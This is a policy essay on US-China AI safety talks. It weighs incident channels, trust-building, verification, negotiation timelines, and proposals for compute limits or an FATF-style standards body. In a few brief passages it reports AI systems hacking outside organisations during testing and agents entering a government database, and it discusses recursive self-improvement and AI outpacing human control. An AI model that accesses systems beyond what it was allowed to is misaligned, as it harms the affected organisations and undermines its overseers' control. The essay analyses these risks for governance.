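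It is unclear whether the dialogue took place. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri described it in Caixin, a Chinese business publication, as due that month, and suggested that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. By early December there was no clear public report that the officials had met, or that they had postponed or cancelled the session. They may have met without announcing it.

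No alert thresholds are public either. Reuters' sources, cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), said the channel was not yet working in mid-November and the two sides still relied on direct contact between senior officials. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The governments might have agreed on thresholds in private, but companies can't report incidents to a standard they haven't seen.

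The Shenzhen meeting produced one possible advance. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. On the Chinese side, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions.

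If Bessent's description is right, the understanding goes much further than the nuclear principle of 2024, because it would apply to decisions that armies make every day. Speed is the main reason for using AI in some of those decisions, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. The governments would have to decide which operations are covered and how much a person must do. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. For now it is weaker evidence of agreement than the 2024 statement, which both governments put in writing.

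The American and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen despite their countries' rivalry. In the days before the meeting, the United States signed a declaration with nine partners to protect AI supply chains, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected to the chip rules.

### Which topics might work?

In 2026 Kimmel polled seven former American officials who had taken part in talks with China under Presidents Obama, Trump or Biden, and six people involved in unofficial dialogues or AI safety. They scored 12 topics for possible official talks, from 1 to 5, on how much each mattered for reducing serious risks and how likely the talks were to make progress on it.

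Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. But the former officials put the feasibility of only two topics above 50 per cent. These were nuclear risk, on which there was already an agreement, and using new AI models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The unofficial group was more hopeful on nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics came out ahead:

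- AI that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- the risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

These results support only tentative conclusions. Kimmel chose the former officials from professional contacts and found the others through contacts and referrals, so neither group is a random sample. In a group of seven, one person changing a score from 2 to 4 moves the average by almost 0.3 points, which could easily reorder topics with similar scores. The former officials had all worked for the American side, and a Chinese negotiator might rate quite different topics as feasible.

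The gap between the groups is still believable. Officials who have watched agreements with China fail should expect more failures, and people who give their time to unofficial dialogues are likely to think that talking works. Neither group is obviously the better judge, because the officials know about past talks, while the dialogue participants know more about risks those talks never covered.

Kimmel is sceptical of answer-led proposals such as Plan A, a scenario in which the two countries declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029. China might see such a deal as a disguised attempt to hold it back, just as it has avoided negotiating limits on its nuclear forces while it is behind and building them up. Kimmel would start with an undemanding exchange of information in a working group on one or two topics, and add more demanding cooperation later. The poll's topics on weapons,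 biosecurity and non-state actors suit this approach because officials can discuss them in technical terms. Bessent's stated aim in May fell within the same area.

### A phone nobody answered, and talks that restarted

An incident channel is only useful if somebody answers. During the crisis over a Chinese spy balloon in 2023, the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to call his Chinese counterpart on the two militaries' crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. Kimmel fears that an AI channel could go unused in the same way.

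This would be especially dangerous with AI because a malfunction can look like an attack. Xiao Qian of CISS warns that governments may struggle to tell the two apart as systems become more autonomous. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, as OpenAI's agents got into an Australian government database. It is unclear how either government would convince the other that it had not ordered the intrusion.

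The two militaries' talks on safety at sea have lasted better. They are based on a 1998 agreement that provides for working groups and an annual meeting between generals, according to UDN. China suspended the talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024 and have taken place twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*.

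The most recent round ran in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that officers reviewed how both sides had followed their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft that year, then agreed on topics for 2027. The American delegation came from the commands that operate in the Pacific. Each meeting therefore gives the people who run the ships and planes something specific to check and sets topics for the next one. The telephone link had no such routine, and a government can easily show its anger by refusing a call during a crisis.

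The maritime talks were routine, but politics still stopped them for about 20 months. The unanswered call came during that gap. The agreement and the rules for encounters were still in place when relations improved, which probably made it easier to restart the talks than to start new ones. This does not prove that the talks prevented a collision.

For AI, the closest equivalent would be regular reports of minor incidents between technical staff who know each other. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) likewise argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking. The Chinese commentary on the November agenda adds that without reports, there would be no record of cases to learn from as the risks change. In mid-November the two governments still relied on contact between senior officials, which does little to create a habit of talking and is the kind of contact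 most likely to be disrupted by a political quarrel.

### Talking in order to change nothing

Sceptics in Washington think China has little reason to concede anything in direct talks and may use long negotiations to preserve the status quo. Kimmel takes this concern seriously and applies it to both governments. Either might want a positive announcement from a difficult summit, a reputation as a responsible power, or a way to delay binding rules. They can also agree on wording that each interprets differently. When Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", he may mean protecting users, or protecting the state and its industry against foreigners.

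The two governments have made such an empty promise before. In 2015 they agreed not to support cyber theft of trade secrets intended to give their companies an advantage. The agreement did not last, and neither government trusted the other to judge its intent.

Chinese scholars make a similar complaint. According to AI Safety in China, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively" into risk assessment frameworks that the United States alone had defined. To Beijing, safety talks could look like a way to inspect Chinese AI while American companies kept developing theirs. Trump's remarks in September about not slowing down and not sharing probably did little to ease that suspicion.

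The record so far gives the sceptics a fair amount of support.

| Talks | Agreed finding? | Change of position? | Rule? | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | Some shared principles among experts, and paired definitions | None clearly traced | None | No rule to keep |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Scientists agreed on dangers and red lines | None traced | None between the governments | No rule to keep |
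| Official talks, 2024 | None published | Probably, by China on nuclear decisions | A principle, not binding | Nobody can check |
| Official talks, 2026 | None published | Yes, both agreed to talk again and to set up a channel | None | The channel was not working by mid-November |

Kimmel replies that the complaints about China are fair but don't make cooperation on safety hopeless. Export controls can stay in economic talks, and the two governments will never agree on censorship, but both want to avoid dangers such as a terrorist group with a biological weapon. Former American officials make a more self-interested case in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). They argue that talks would give Washington a better view of China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

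That second argument works only if Chinese officials reveal something, but it gives them a reason not to. Kimmel's argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on goodwill. A government that wants to stall can still gain from hearing that a widely available model helps people make pathogens. It can act on the warning at home without conceding anything.

The sceptics' claim can also be checked, because a working channel would require each government to name the people who answer, make its companies report to them, and occasionally admit to an embarrassing failure. A government that talks only to delay would avoid all three. Neither government had publicly done any of them for the channel by early December, but the channel was barely ten weeks old, and the presidents expected to meet again that month at the G20 in Miami.

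## Does taking part in such talks build trust?

Defenders of talks that have produced no rules often say the talks build trust. In a May 2026 CISS podcast, *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?*, Chinese veterans of unofficial AI dialogues discussed, among other topics, whether Track II is "merely talking". It is hard to tell whether talks build trust, partly because people use "trust" to mean at least three things, and talks can produce one without the others.

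Participants may come to like or respect each other. Researchers measure this with questionnaires or by watching behaviour, such as how much money people give to members of the other group. Participants may also gain confidence in a shared finding. A researcher could ask each side's experts separately how likely the finding is to be right, but a government shows confidence more clearly when it relies on the finding at its own expense. European governments did this when they accepted unequal sulphur cuts based on the RAINS model.

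Finally, one state may expect another to keep its word. The political scientist Andrew Kydd treats this expectation as a probability, but governments don't publish such numbers. *Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016) looks instead at whether a leader willingly accepts a new vulnerability to the other state. A binding rule depends most on this kind of trust. Friendship between delegates doesn't guarantee it, because a delegate can like a rival and still report home that the rival's government will cheat.

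### What contact does to people

Most of the evidence on whether contact leads people to like each other comes from research on prejudice. In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed that contact between groups reduces prejudice when they meet as equals, share a goal, cooperate on it and have the support of the authorities. Official talks between two great powers on a list of shared questions come fairly close to meeting these conditions.

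*A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) pooled 515 studies of about 250,000 people in 38 countries. More contact between groups was associated with less prejudice in 94 per cent of the samples. The average correlation was about −0.21, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one, so contact accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in prejudice.

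Tolerant people may seek out more contact, which would produce the same correlation. But the relationship was stronger, at −0.28, when participants had no choice about meeting, and it reached −0.34 in experiments. People also thought better of the whole group, including members they had never met. Studies that find nothing often go unpublished, which could bias these results. Most of Pettigrew and Tropp's checks for this bias were reassuring, but one made the overall relationship disappear, leaving it only in the studies with strong controls.

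Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, used stricter criteria. They accepted only studies that assigned contact at random and measured the result at least a day later, and found 27. On average, contact reduced prejudice by 0.39 standard deviations. If prejudice follows a bell curve, the typical participant would end up less prejudiced than about 65 per cent of people in the control group. For prejudice against ethnic, racial and religious groups and immigrants, the reduction was 0.25, which lowers that figure to about 60 per cent. In the three studies whose researchers had committed to an analysis plan in advance, the reduction was 0.016, or practically zero.

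One of those three took place in northern Nigeria, where young Christian and Muslim men attended 16 weeks of computer classes, some mixed and some with only one religion. The mixed classes did not reduce prejudice. Men in them discriminated less than men in the single-religion classes, but only because the single-religion classes had made men discriminate more than those who took no class.

None of the 27 studies tested the effect of contact on racial or ethnic prejudice in people over 25, so they are a poor guide to how contact affects middle-aged diplomats. Prejudice is also probably not the main thing that divides the United States and China.

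Malhotra and Liyanage (2005), in *Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts*, compared people from opposing sides of Sri Lanka's conflict who had attended a four-day peace workshop with two control groups. A year after the workshop, the participants still showed more empathy towards the other ethnic group. They also donated more money to help its poor children, which is harder to fake than an answer on a questionnaire.

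Still, people who go to a peace workshop may already have been more sympathetic. Unless a lottery decides who attends, control groups can only partly correct for this. The study easily met Paluck and colleagues' requirement for a delayed result but is not among their 27 studies, probably because places weren't assigned at random. Empathy is also very different from trust between states. A Sinhalese student may feel for Tamil families and still expect Tamil leaders to break a ceasefire.

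### Taking it home

Track II participants are usually older than workshop students and closer to power. Kaye's RAND study *Talking to the Enemy* (2007) examined unofficial security talks in the Middle East and South Asia. About 750 people, some 200 of them from the military, took part in the Middle Eastern talks in the 1990s. Kaye divides the work of such talks into three stages: socialisation, when participants learn new ideas; filtering, when the ideas spread to parliaments, the media and the public; and policy adjustment, when a government acts on them.

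The talks were most successful at socialisation. Before the 1990s few people in either region knew much about arms control, and the talks created large networks of people who did. Senior Iranian advisers gave speeches that closely matched the language of the meetings. But participants didn't necessarily grow fonder of each other. Kaye found that they could come to value cooperation with a country they still viewed negatively, and that some went home with a worse opinion of their adversary. A worse opinion isn't always a sign of failure, since the participant may have learned something true about the adversary's intentions.

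Filtering was often the weakest stage, especially in the Middle East, where participants were cautious about publicising what they had learned because domestic opponents could use cooperation with an enemy against them. Talks were also hardest to hold when tension was high and governments most needed another channel. Results were better in South Asia, where India and Pakistan officially adopted several measures that unofficial groups had discussed first, such as giving notice of ballistic missile tests. A Pakistani general who had attended many of the talks also became ambassador to Washington.

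It is hard to know how much of this to credit to the talks. Organisers invite people who have influence or may get it, so some participants will reach high office whatever happens at the meetings. A retired official may also bring an idea from the government to the talks, and it then looks like a product of the talks when the government adopts it. To tell whether the talks had an effect, a researcher would need to know what the government thought beforehand and what its participants advised afterwards, and would ideally compare that government with a similar one that had no talks. Kaye's two regions can't provide that comparison because both had plenty of talks. The same gaps in the evidence make the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue hard to judge.

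Kaye recommends inviting some people who are hostile to the process, since they may hold important posts later. This is sensible, but it makes early meetings less friendly, so an organiser who judges success by participants' goodwill would be tempted to leave hostile people out.

### Acts that a cheat would avoid

If a delegate returns home convinced that the other government is sincere, colleagues will ask how anyone can know. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argued that states can learn this from costly signals, which are acts that require a sacrifice an untrustworthy state would not think worthwhile. These signals work if trustworthy states will take greater risks to cooperate than untrustworthy states will.

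Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's model with a simple game. Two states meet twice and choose each time whether to cooperate. Neither knows whether the other is well-meaning or hostile. A well-meaning state gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits the other state. For a hostile state, these two payoffs are swapped. Either kind gets −1 if the other state exploits it and 0 if neither cooperates. In the first meeting, all payoffs are multiplied by *α*, which represents how much is at stake.

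Suppose each state thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other is well-meaning. If they met only once, a well-meaning state would expect ⅓ × 2 − ⅔ × 1 = 0 from cooperating and ⅓ × 1 = 0.33 from refusing, so it would refuse. With two meetings, it can use the first to show that it is well-meaning. The table gives the expected total from both meetings, assuming everyone treats cooperation at the first meeting as proof of good intent.

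| Stakes at the first meeting | Well-meaning state cooperates first | Well-meaning state refuses | Hostile state cooperates first | Hostile state refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *α* = 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| *α* = 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| *α* = 3 | 0.67 | 1.00 | −0.33 | 2.00 |

When the stakes are 0.2, a hostile state also cooperates at first, because it gives up very little and can exploit the other state later. Cooperation therefore doesn't show that a state means well. When the stakes are 3, even a well-meaning state doesn't dare to cooperate. At 0.8, a hostile state expects 0.40 from pretending (⅓ × (0.8 + 2) − ⅔ × 0.8) and 0.53 from exploiting the other state at once (⅓ × 1.6), so it doesn't pretend. Only a well-meaning state cooperates, which makes cooperation a credible signal.

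Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, almost all students, play the game for money. After the first round, players guessed which kind of partner they had and rated their confidence as a percentage, which gave the experiment a numerical measure of trust. Well-meaning players made less than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves when the first-round stakes were lowest, and nearly 85 per cent when they were highest. Well-meaning pairs cooperated most often in the second round when the first had middling stakes, as Kydd's theory predicts.

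However, Kydd had also concluded that the right first step can work no matter how little the two states trust each other at first, and the students did much worse than that. When players started with a one-in-three chance of a well-meaning partner, well-meaning pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at middling stakes. Real audiences may be even harder to persuade. *Price of Peace* (2020) reports survey experiments on the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Costly signals were most likely to change the minds of the Americans who least needed reassurance, so the signals pushed opinion further apart.

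By Kydd's standard, attending a meeting is a poor signal. It takes little more than a delegation's time, and a government that wants to stall has as much reason to go as one that wants an agreement. Soviet scientists went to Asilomar while their government was secretly working on biological weapons. Agreeing on a list of questions is only slightly more demanding than attending.

Sharing data on AI incidents can be a better signal, depending on the incident. A good signal has to be harder on a government that is cheating than on an honest one. Reporting a fault that journalists have already found requires no sacrifice. Promptly reporting a serious failure that nobody abroad could have discovered reveals a weakness and invites follow-up questions, which would be most dangerous for a government with something to hide. Opening a facility to visitors is a stronger signal still, provided they have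 some say over which one they see and when, since any government can prepare one building for show. Handing over a model's parameters would be a great sacrifice for any government, so a refusal would prove little about its honesty.

Yoder and Spaniel (2022) argue in *Costly Concealment* that a state can reassure others without specific acts of sacrifice. In their model, keeping up a cooperative public position can be enough, because a hostile state would find it burdensome to hide its aims. If they are right, years of constructive participation in talks provide some reassurance, though presumably less when the government can easily keep secrets.

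### Can verification replace trust?

A government that can check what its rival does might not need to trust it. John Kerry, then the American secretary of state, defended the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran by insisting that no part of it depended on "promises or trust". American officials reasoned similarly during the Cold War, demanding intrusive inspections because they expected the Soviet Union to cheat. Applied to AI, this argument supports funding ways to detect large training runs before funding more dialogues.

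But governments have to agree to inspections, and letting inspectors in exposes a country to spying and its leader to political attack at home. Soviet fear of spying helped prevent a ban on underground nuclear tests in 1963, even as seismic monitoring improved. Wheeler and colleagues therefore argue that intrusive verification requires some trust. Their example is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union abolished a whole class of nuclear missiles.

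Mikhail Gorbachev first accepted on-site inspections in 1986, at a conference in Stockholm on military confidence-building. The Soviet general staff, the defence ministry and the KGB opposed this, and the chief of the general staff accused the Soviet negotiator of "state treason". In June 1987 Gorbachev accepted inspections of the sites where the Soviet Union made and stored the missiles. Wheeler and colleagues think Gorbachev took these risks because he had come to believe, in meetings with Ronald Reagan, that Reagan would not exploit them. Gorbachev was less sure that Reagan could deliver what he promised, because Reagan's party had lost the Senate and a scandal was weakening his administration.

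Others think that the failing Soviet economy left Gorbachev no choice. Wheeler and colleagues reply that Gorbachev's main rivals for the leadership in 1985 faced the same economy and would probably have chosen confrontation. Their argument is reasonable, but some of the evidence for personal trust comes from memoirs written after the Cold War had ended well. In 1996 Gorbachev remembered an April 1987 meeting with US Secretary of State George Shultz as a milestone, but at the time he complained to the Politburo that Shultz had brought nothing new.

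Forsberg's comparison in *Power, interests and trust* gives the argument some independent support. Soviet relations with West Germany changed profoundly in these years, while relations with Japan stayed stuck. Forsberg attributes much of the difference to trust, which took communication to build. But Japan also had a territorial dispute with Moscow, so trust was not the only difference between the two cases.

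The leaders still needed inspections even though they trusted each other. Wheeler and colleagues accept that neither leader could have won over the sceptics at home without inspections.

The American response to Gorbachev's concessions also mattered, although Washington gave little in return. According to Abraham Sofaer, Shultz's legal adviser, the administration followed three principles: it would not try to undermine the Soviet system, it would keep negotiating on arms despite other disputes, and it would not gloat. Wheeler and colleagues think this restraint was enough to convince Gorbachev that further concessions would be safe. The first government to report a serious AI incident to its rival will be looking for similar restraint. If Washington responded to a Chinese report with new export controls, or Beijing used an American report for propaganda, the government that had reported the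 incident would probably not report another.

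## Does starting with questions take more time than AI allows?

People who want rules on AI now object that AI may become dangerous before talks finish, even if the talks can build trust or produce findings. The earlier cases give a rough idea of how long talks take. The table shows the time from when governments first had experts from rival countries study a problem together to when states adopted a binding limit, even if the limit took effect later.

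| Subject | Start of the count | First binding limit | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear testing | 1958, when experts from both blocs met in Geneva | 1963, for tests in the air, in space and under water | 5 |
| Ozone | 1977, when UNEP called government experts together to plan joint research | 1987 | 10 |
| Climate | 1988, when governments founded the IPCC | 1997, for developed countries | 9 |
| Biological weapons verification | 1991, when the convention's members set up VEREX | None | 35 so far |
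| Autonomous weapons | 2014, when experts first met under the CCW | None | 12 so far |

The median is ten years, and it won't change however long the two unfinished talks last. If we count from the Bletchley summit in November 2023, AI talks would reach the ten-year mark in late 2033. But the start dates are debatable. Climate took 17 years if we count from the first Villach meeting in 1980, and ozone took 16 months if we count from the Rome workshop in 1986. The nuclear figure also understates how long the talks took, because the treaty that bans underground tests took 38 years and still isn't in force.

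The inquiries took little of this time. The Geneva experts finished in seven weeks, and VEREX and the IPCC each took about two years to report. Governments spent most of the remaining years bargaining or avoiding it. Autonomous weapons are the exception, since the definition alone took 12 years, though several governments were not trying to settle it quickly.

Proposals that began with a rule have often been slow too. In 1959 Eisenhower offered to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and the Soviets accepted four years later. Russia favoured a treaty on cyberspace in the 1990s, and there still isn't one. The best precedent for starting with a prohibition is the landmine treaty, which governments signed in December 1997, 14 months after Canada invited them to negotiate a complete ban. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, and their absence would matter much more for AI.

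Skipping the inquiry might therefore save just a year or two out of ten, but that could be decisive if governments have only two or three years.

### How fast is AI changing?

The AI Security Institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI might outpace human control, the warning behind Burnham's speech of 30 November 2026. They were "highly uncertain" about this, but found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). They were especially worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement.

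The business magazine Inc. Russia reports some of the figures behind the letter. In August, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26 per cent of the company's research tasks, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was overseeing almost six working days' worth of AI agents' output every day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of the year. The directors thought that this could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027. Even partial automation worried them, because AI systems may write more code and run more experiments than people can check. Companies would then have to leave the checking to other AI systems, and mistakes that those systems miss could affect the next generation of models.

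The institute also measures the length of the cyber tasks that AI can complete by itself. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, that length was doubling every eight months, then every five months or less by February 2026, and faster still with the newest models. To see what this would mean for diplomacy, suppose a model can now handle tasks that take a person one hour.

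| Time that passes | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months (from the ozone workshop to the treaty) | 4 hours | 9 hours |
| 5 years (from the Geneva experts to the 1963 treaty) | about 180 hours | about 4,100 hours, or two working years |

Only negotiators on the first schedule would be regulating something that resembled what their experts had studied. The five-year figures are only an illustration, since nobody knows whether the trend will continue. In the spring, the institute said it was unclear whether the faster progress was an isolated jump or a new trend, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported. The best models had almost completely solved the institute's longest tasks, so the test was becoming a less useful measure.

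The evaluation group METR tried to measure the acceleration inside Anthropic and found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. It also found that AI's own contribution explained most of the change, though with substantial uncertainty. Anthropic's White (2026) repeated these results in a letter to a parliamentary committee on 4 December, but refused to hand over the redacted parts of the report. White said they could help other developers go faster, and accepted that withholding them made METR's work harder to verify. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that METR considered the redacted evidence the most useful it had seen. Governments are therefore being asked to hurry partly on the basis of evidence they can't examine.

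There are also signs of limits. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46 per cent of research tasks lasting a few hours but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in one category. The British letter adds that shortages of computing power and data might slow progress, as might AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results.

Still, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher. By its own measurements, OpenAI met its previous target, an automated "research intern", on time in September, though a company's target is not a forecast. March 2028 is four months after the summit where Burnham hopes to agree the Manchester Compact. If OpenAI comes close to meeting that date, governments have about as long as the ozone negotiators had after their first workshop, but AI diplomats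 don't yet have a mandate to negotiate a binding text.

### The case for a limit now

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, start with the rule and draft it in full. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned about superintelligence. Under their agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence until developers can make it safe, which might take decades.

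Governments don't need to know exactly how large the danger is. Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent, and governments already impose strict precautions, for example in the nuclear industry, against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. More research might lower the estimate, but only an enormous drop would change the conclusion. Anyone who accepts this comparison has little reason to wait for another assessment.

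The agreement would limit the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the limit. People could keep using existing models.

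To enforce the limit, governments would track the specialised chips that large training runs need. They would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work, inspections and whistleblowers, and follow new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. A rough calculation supports that threshold. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them do about 1.4 × 10²¹ a day and would need two years to reach 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could not easily break the ban. But it could pass 10²² in about a week, so the coalition would have more trouble catching unapproved runs in the middle range.

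Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they set the limit low for that reason. Setting a limit partly avoids the problem in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, where cooperation collapsed because players didn't know where the danger began. States would at least know the legal limit, and sanctions would give them a reason to stay below it. But a government that thinks the danger starts at a scale a thousand times above the limit would still see the limit as almost pure loss.

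The best argument for hurrying is that delay may make a limit harder to enforce. Better algorithms let developers build a more capable model with the same amount of computation, so a fixed limit on computation permits more capable models each year. Chips also spread, and more countries learn to make them. Delay had the opposite effect for nuclear tests, because a decade of research made explosions much easier to detect. A long inquiry into AI could reach a sound conclusion only after governments have lost the means to act on it.

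Others also want to act first, but not necessarily with this design. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, urged governments in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) to prohibit superintelligence now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". When 20 leaders published the Nordic call for control of frontier AI, Brakel replied for the Future of Life Institute in *We must pressure AI companies* (2026) that companies should limit recursive self-improvement immediately. *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, proposes slowing development first and using the time to build verification, independent assessment and incident monitoring. This proposal is close to what the biologists did in 1974, though they had much less to lose.

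Scher and colleagues acknowledge the main weakness of their agreement, writing that "there does not yet exist the political will" for it. They describe it as an end goal that governments could approach in stages. They also accept that the agreement would mean giving up some benefits of AI, ending the American lead and possibly exposing secrets to inspectors.

The will has grown in some places since they wrote. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) reports that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked Washington in July 2026 to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier". The commentary argues that auditors with broad access to the companies could verify a slowdown without new technology. But President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president,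 according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

If enough is already known and only political will is missing, a ready-made treaty does not by itself save time. Advocates of starting with questions have the same problem, because they would need to show that findings create political will, and so far there is only modest evidence that they do.

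### Does it take a crisis?

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Chatham House, March 2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis, "when the costs of inaction become too great to ignore." In *The world isn't governing AI fast enough*, Bremmer (2026) reached a similar view after talking to officials at the General Assembly in September. He expects a major crisis before any meaningful response unless governments act first.

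In several of the cases, such as the treaties that followed Chernobyl and the Cuban missile crisis, a crisis explains the timing better than any finding does. The ozone treaty is the main counterexample, because governments had set its target date before anyone announced the ozone hole.

A more direct test came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their systems had hacked outside organisations during testing (Taylor, 2026, *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*). More than four months later, governments had called for exploring an institution, held a Security Council meeting and set up an American-Chinese channel that was not yet working. Governments had agreed a treaty in the same amount of time after Chernobyl.

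No deaths have been reported from these incidents, so one could say they were too small to count as a crisis. But any incident that fails to produce a rule can be called too small, which makes the argument hard to test. The argument is more useful as a forecast than as a plan. People who fear losing control of a superintelligent system can't rely on it, since they don't expect a second chance. It makes more sense for cyberattacks, which governments would survive and could learn from.

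### A standards body without a treaty

In Foreign Affairs on 3 December, Trager (2026), co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers what governments could do before a crisis. He sees little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of AI, but thinks states could set up an international standards body within months.

The model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which works against money laundering. The G7, a group of large rich democracies, created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, so no parliament had to ratify a treaty. It assesses each country's laws and regulators rather than individual banks, and publicly lists countries that fall short. Banks then charge those countries more or stop dealing with them, because mistakes with a risky customer can lead to huge fines and cut a bank off from the dollar. The FATF has grown from 16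 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its standards.

An AI body would work much the same way. Members might agree to forbid the release of models that pose serious biological risks, require outside evaluation, and allow recursive self-improvement only under strict supervision and where people can stop it. Checking whether a country had adopted such rules would mostly mean reading its laws. The body could use data from cloud computing providers and developers to check whether companies obeyed. Members would refuse to trade AI products, chips or chip-making equipment with countries that failed to meet the standards.

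This proposal avoids the hardest disputes in the earlier cases, since no state has to admit foreign inspectors and no single state can veto a text for everyone. It is also closer to starting with questions than it looks, because Trager's model, the FATF, began with a question, a short deadline and a group of governments that already wanted to act. The 1989 declaration asked the FATF to assess existing cooperation, consider further measures and report by April 1990. The FATF issued 40 recommendations that year.

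Leverage would be a problem for an AI body. The FATF could isolate a small country because it had the backing of the United States, which controls access to the dollar, but an AI body would mainly need to influence the United States itself and China. Trager thinks both would probably join if their trading partners did, and points out that the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan supply things that chip makers can't easily replace. But several of these countries depend on American protection, and it is hard to picture them refusing to supply American companies. Denying access to their markets would be less drastic. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal for countries such as India, Japan and Brazil to admit only AI products that have passed agreed tests and audits. Companies might well comply for the revenue, though the requirement wouldn't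 cover models that they use only inside their own laboratories.

### Can inquiry and negotiation overlap?

Those who favor starting with questions can reply that bargaining can begin before the inquiry is finished. On acid rain, governments agreed on an equal cut in 1985 while scientists were still developing the RAINS model, then used the model to set a more precise rule in 1994. The ozone negotiators also signed before researchers had linked the Antarctic hole to CFCs, and tightened the limits later. In the nuclear talks, though, new test data arrived two months into the negotiations and showed that the experts' figures for underground explosions were wrong. Bargaining during the inquiry saves time if governments can start with a crude rule and revise it, but it is riskier if the agreement depends on one disputed number.

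Deadlines have a mixed record. Governments met the 1987 target for ozone and the 2015 target for a climate agreement, but missed the ones for the biological weapons protocol and the Seoul proposals on AI thresholds. A deadline seems to help when someone is responsible for the next step and the major powers want a result, or can at least accept one, but it can't make them want one. Most AI deadlines are for reports and meetings, such as the UN panel's full report in 2027.

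Governments could also agree in advance what they will do if researchers find something, such as pausing training when a model passes a certain test. This is attractive because a state might agree to the step even if it doubts that researchers will ever make the finding. AI companies now propose similar arrangements. OpenAI wants developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they pass each capability threshold in a series. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help train its successors, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic's own voluntary wait is 14 days.

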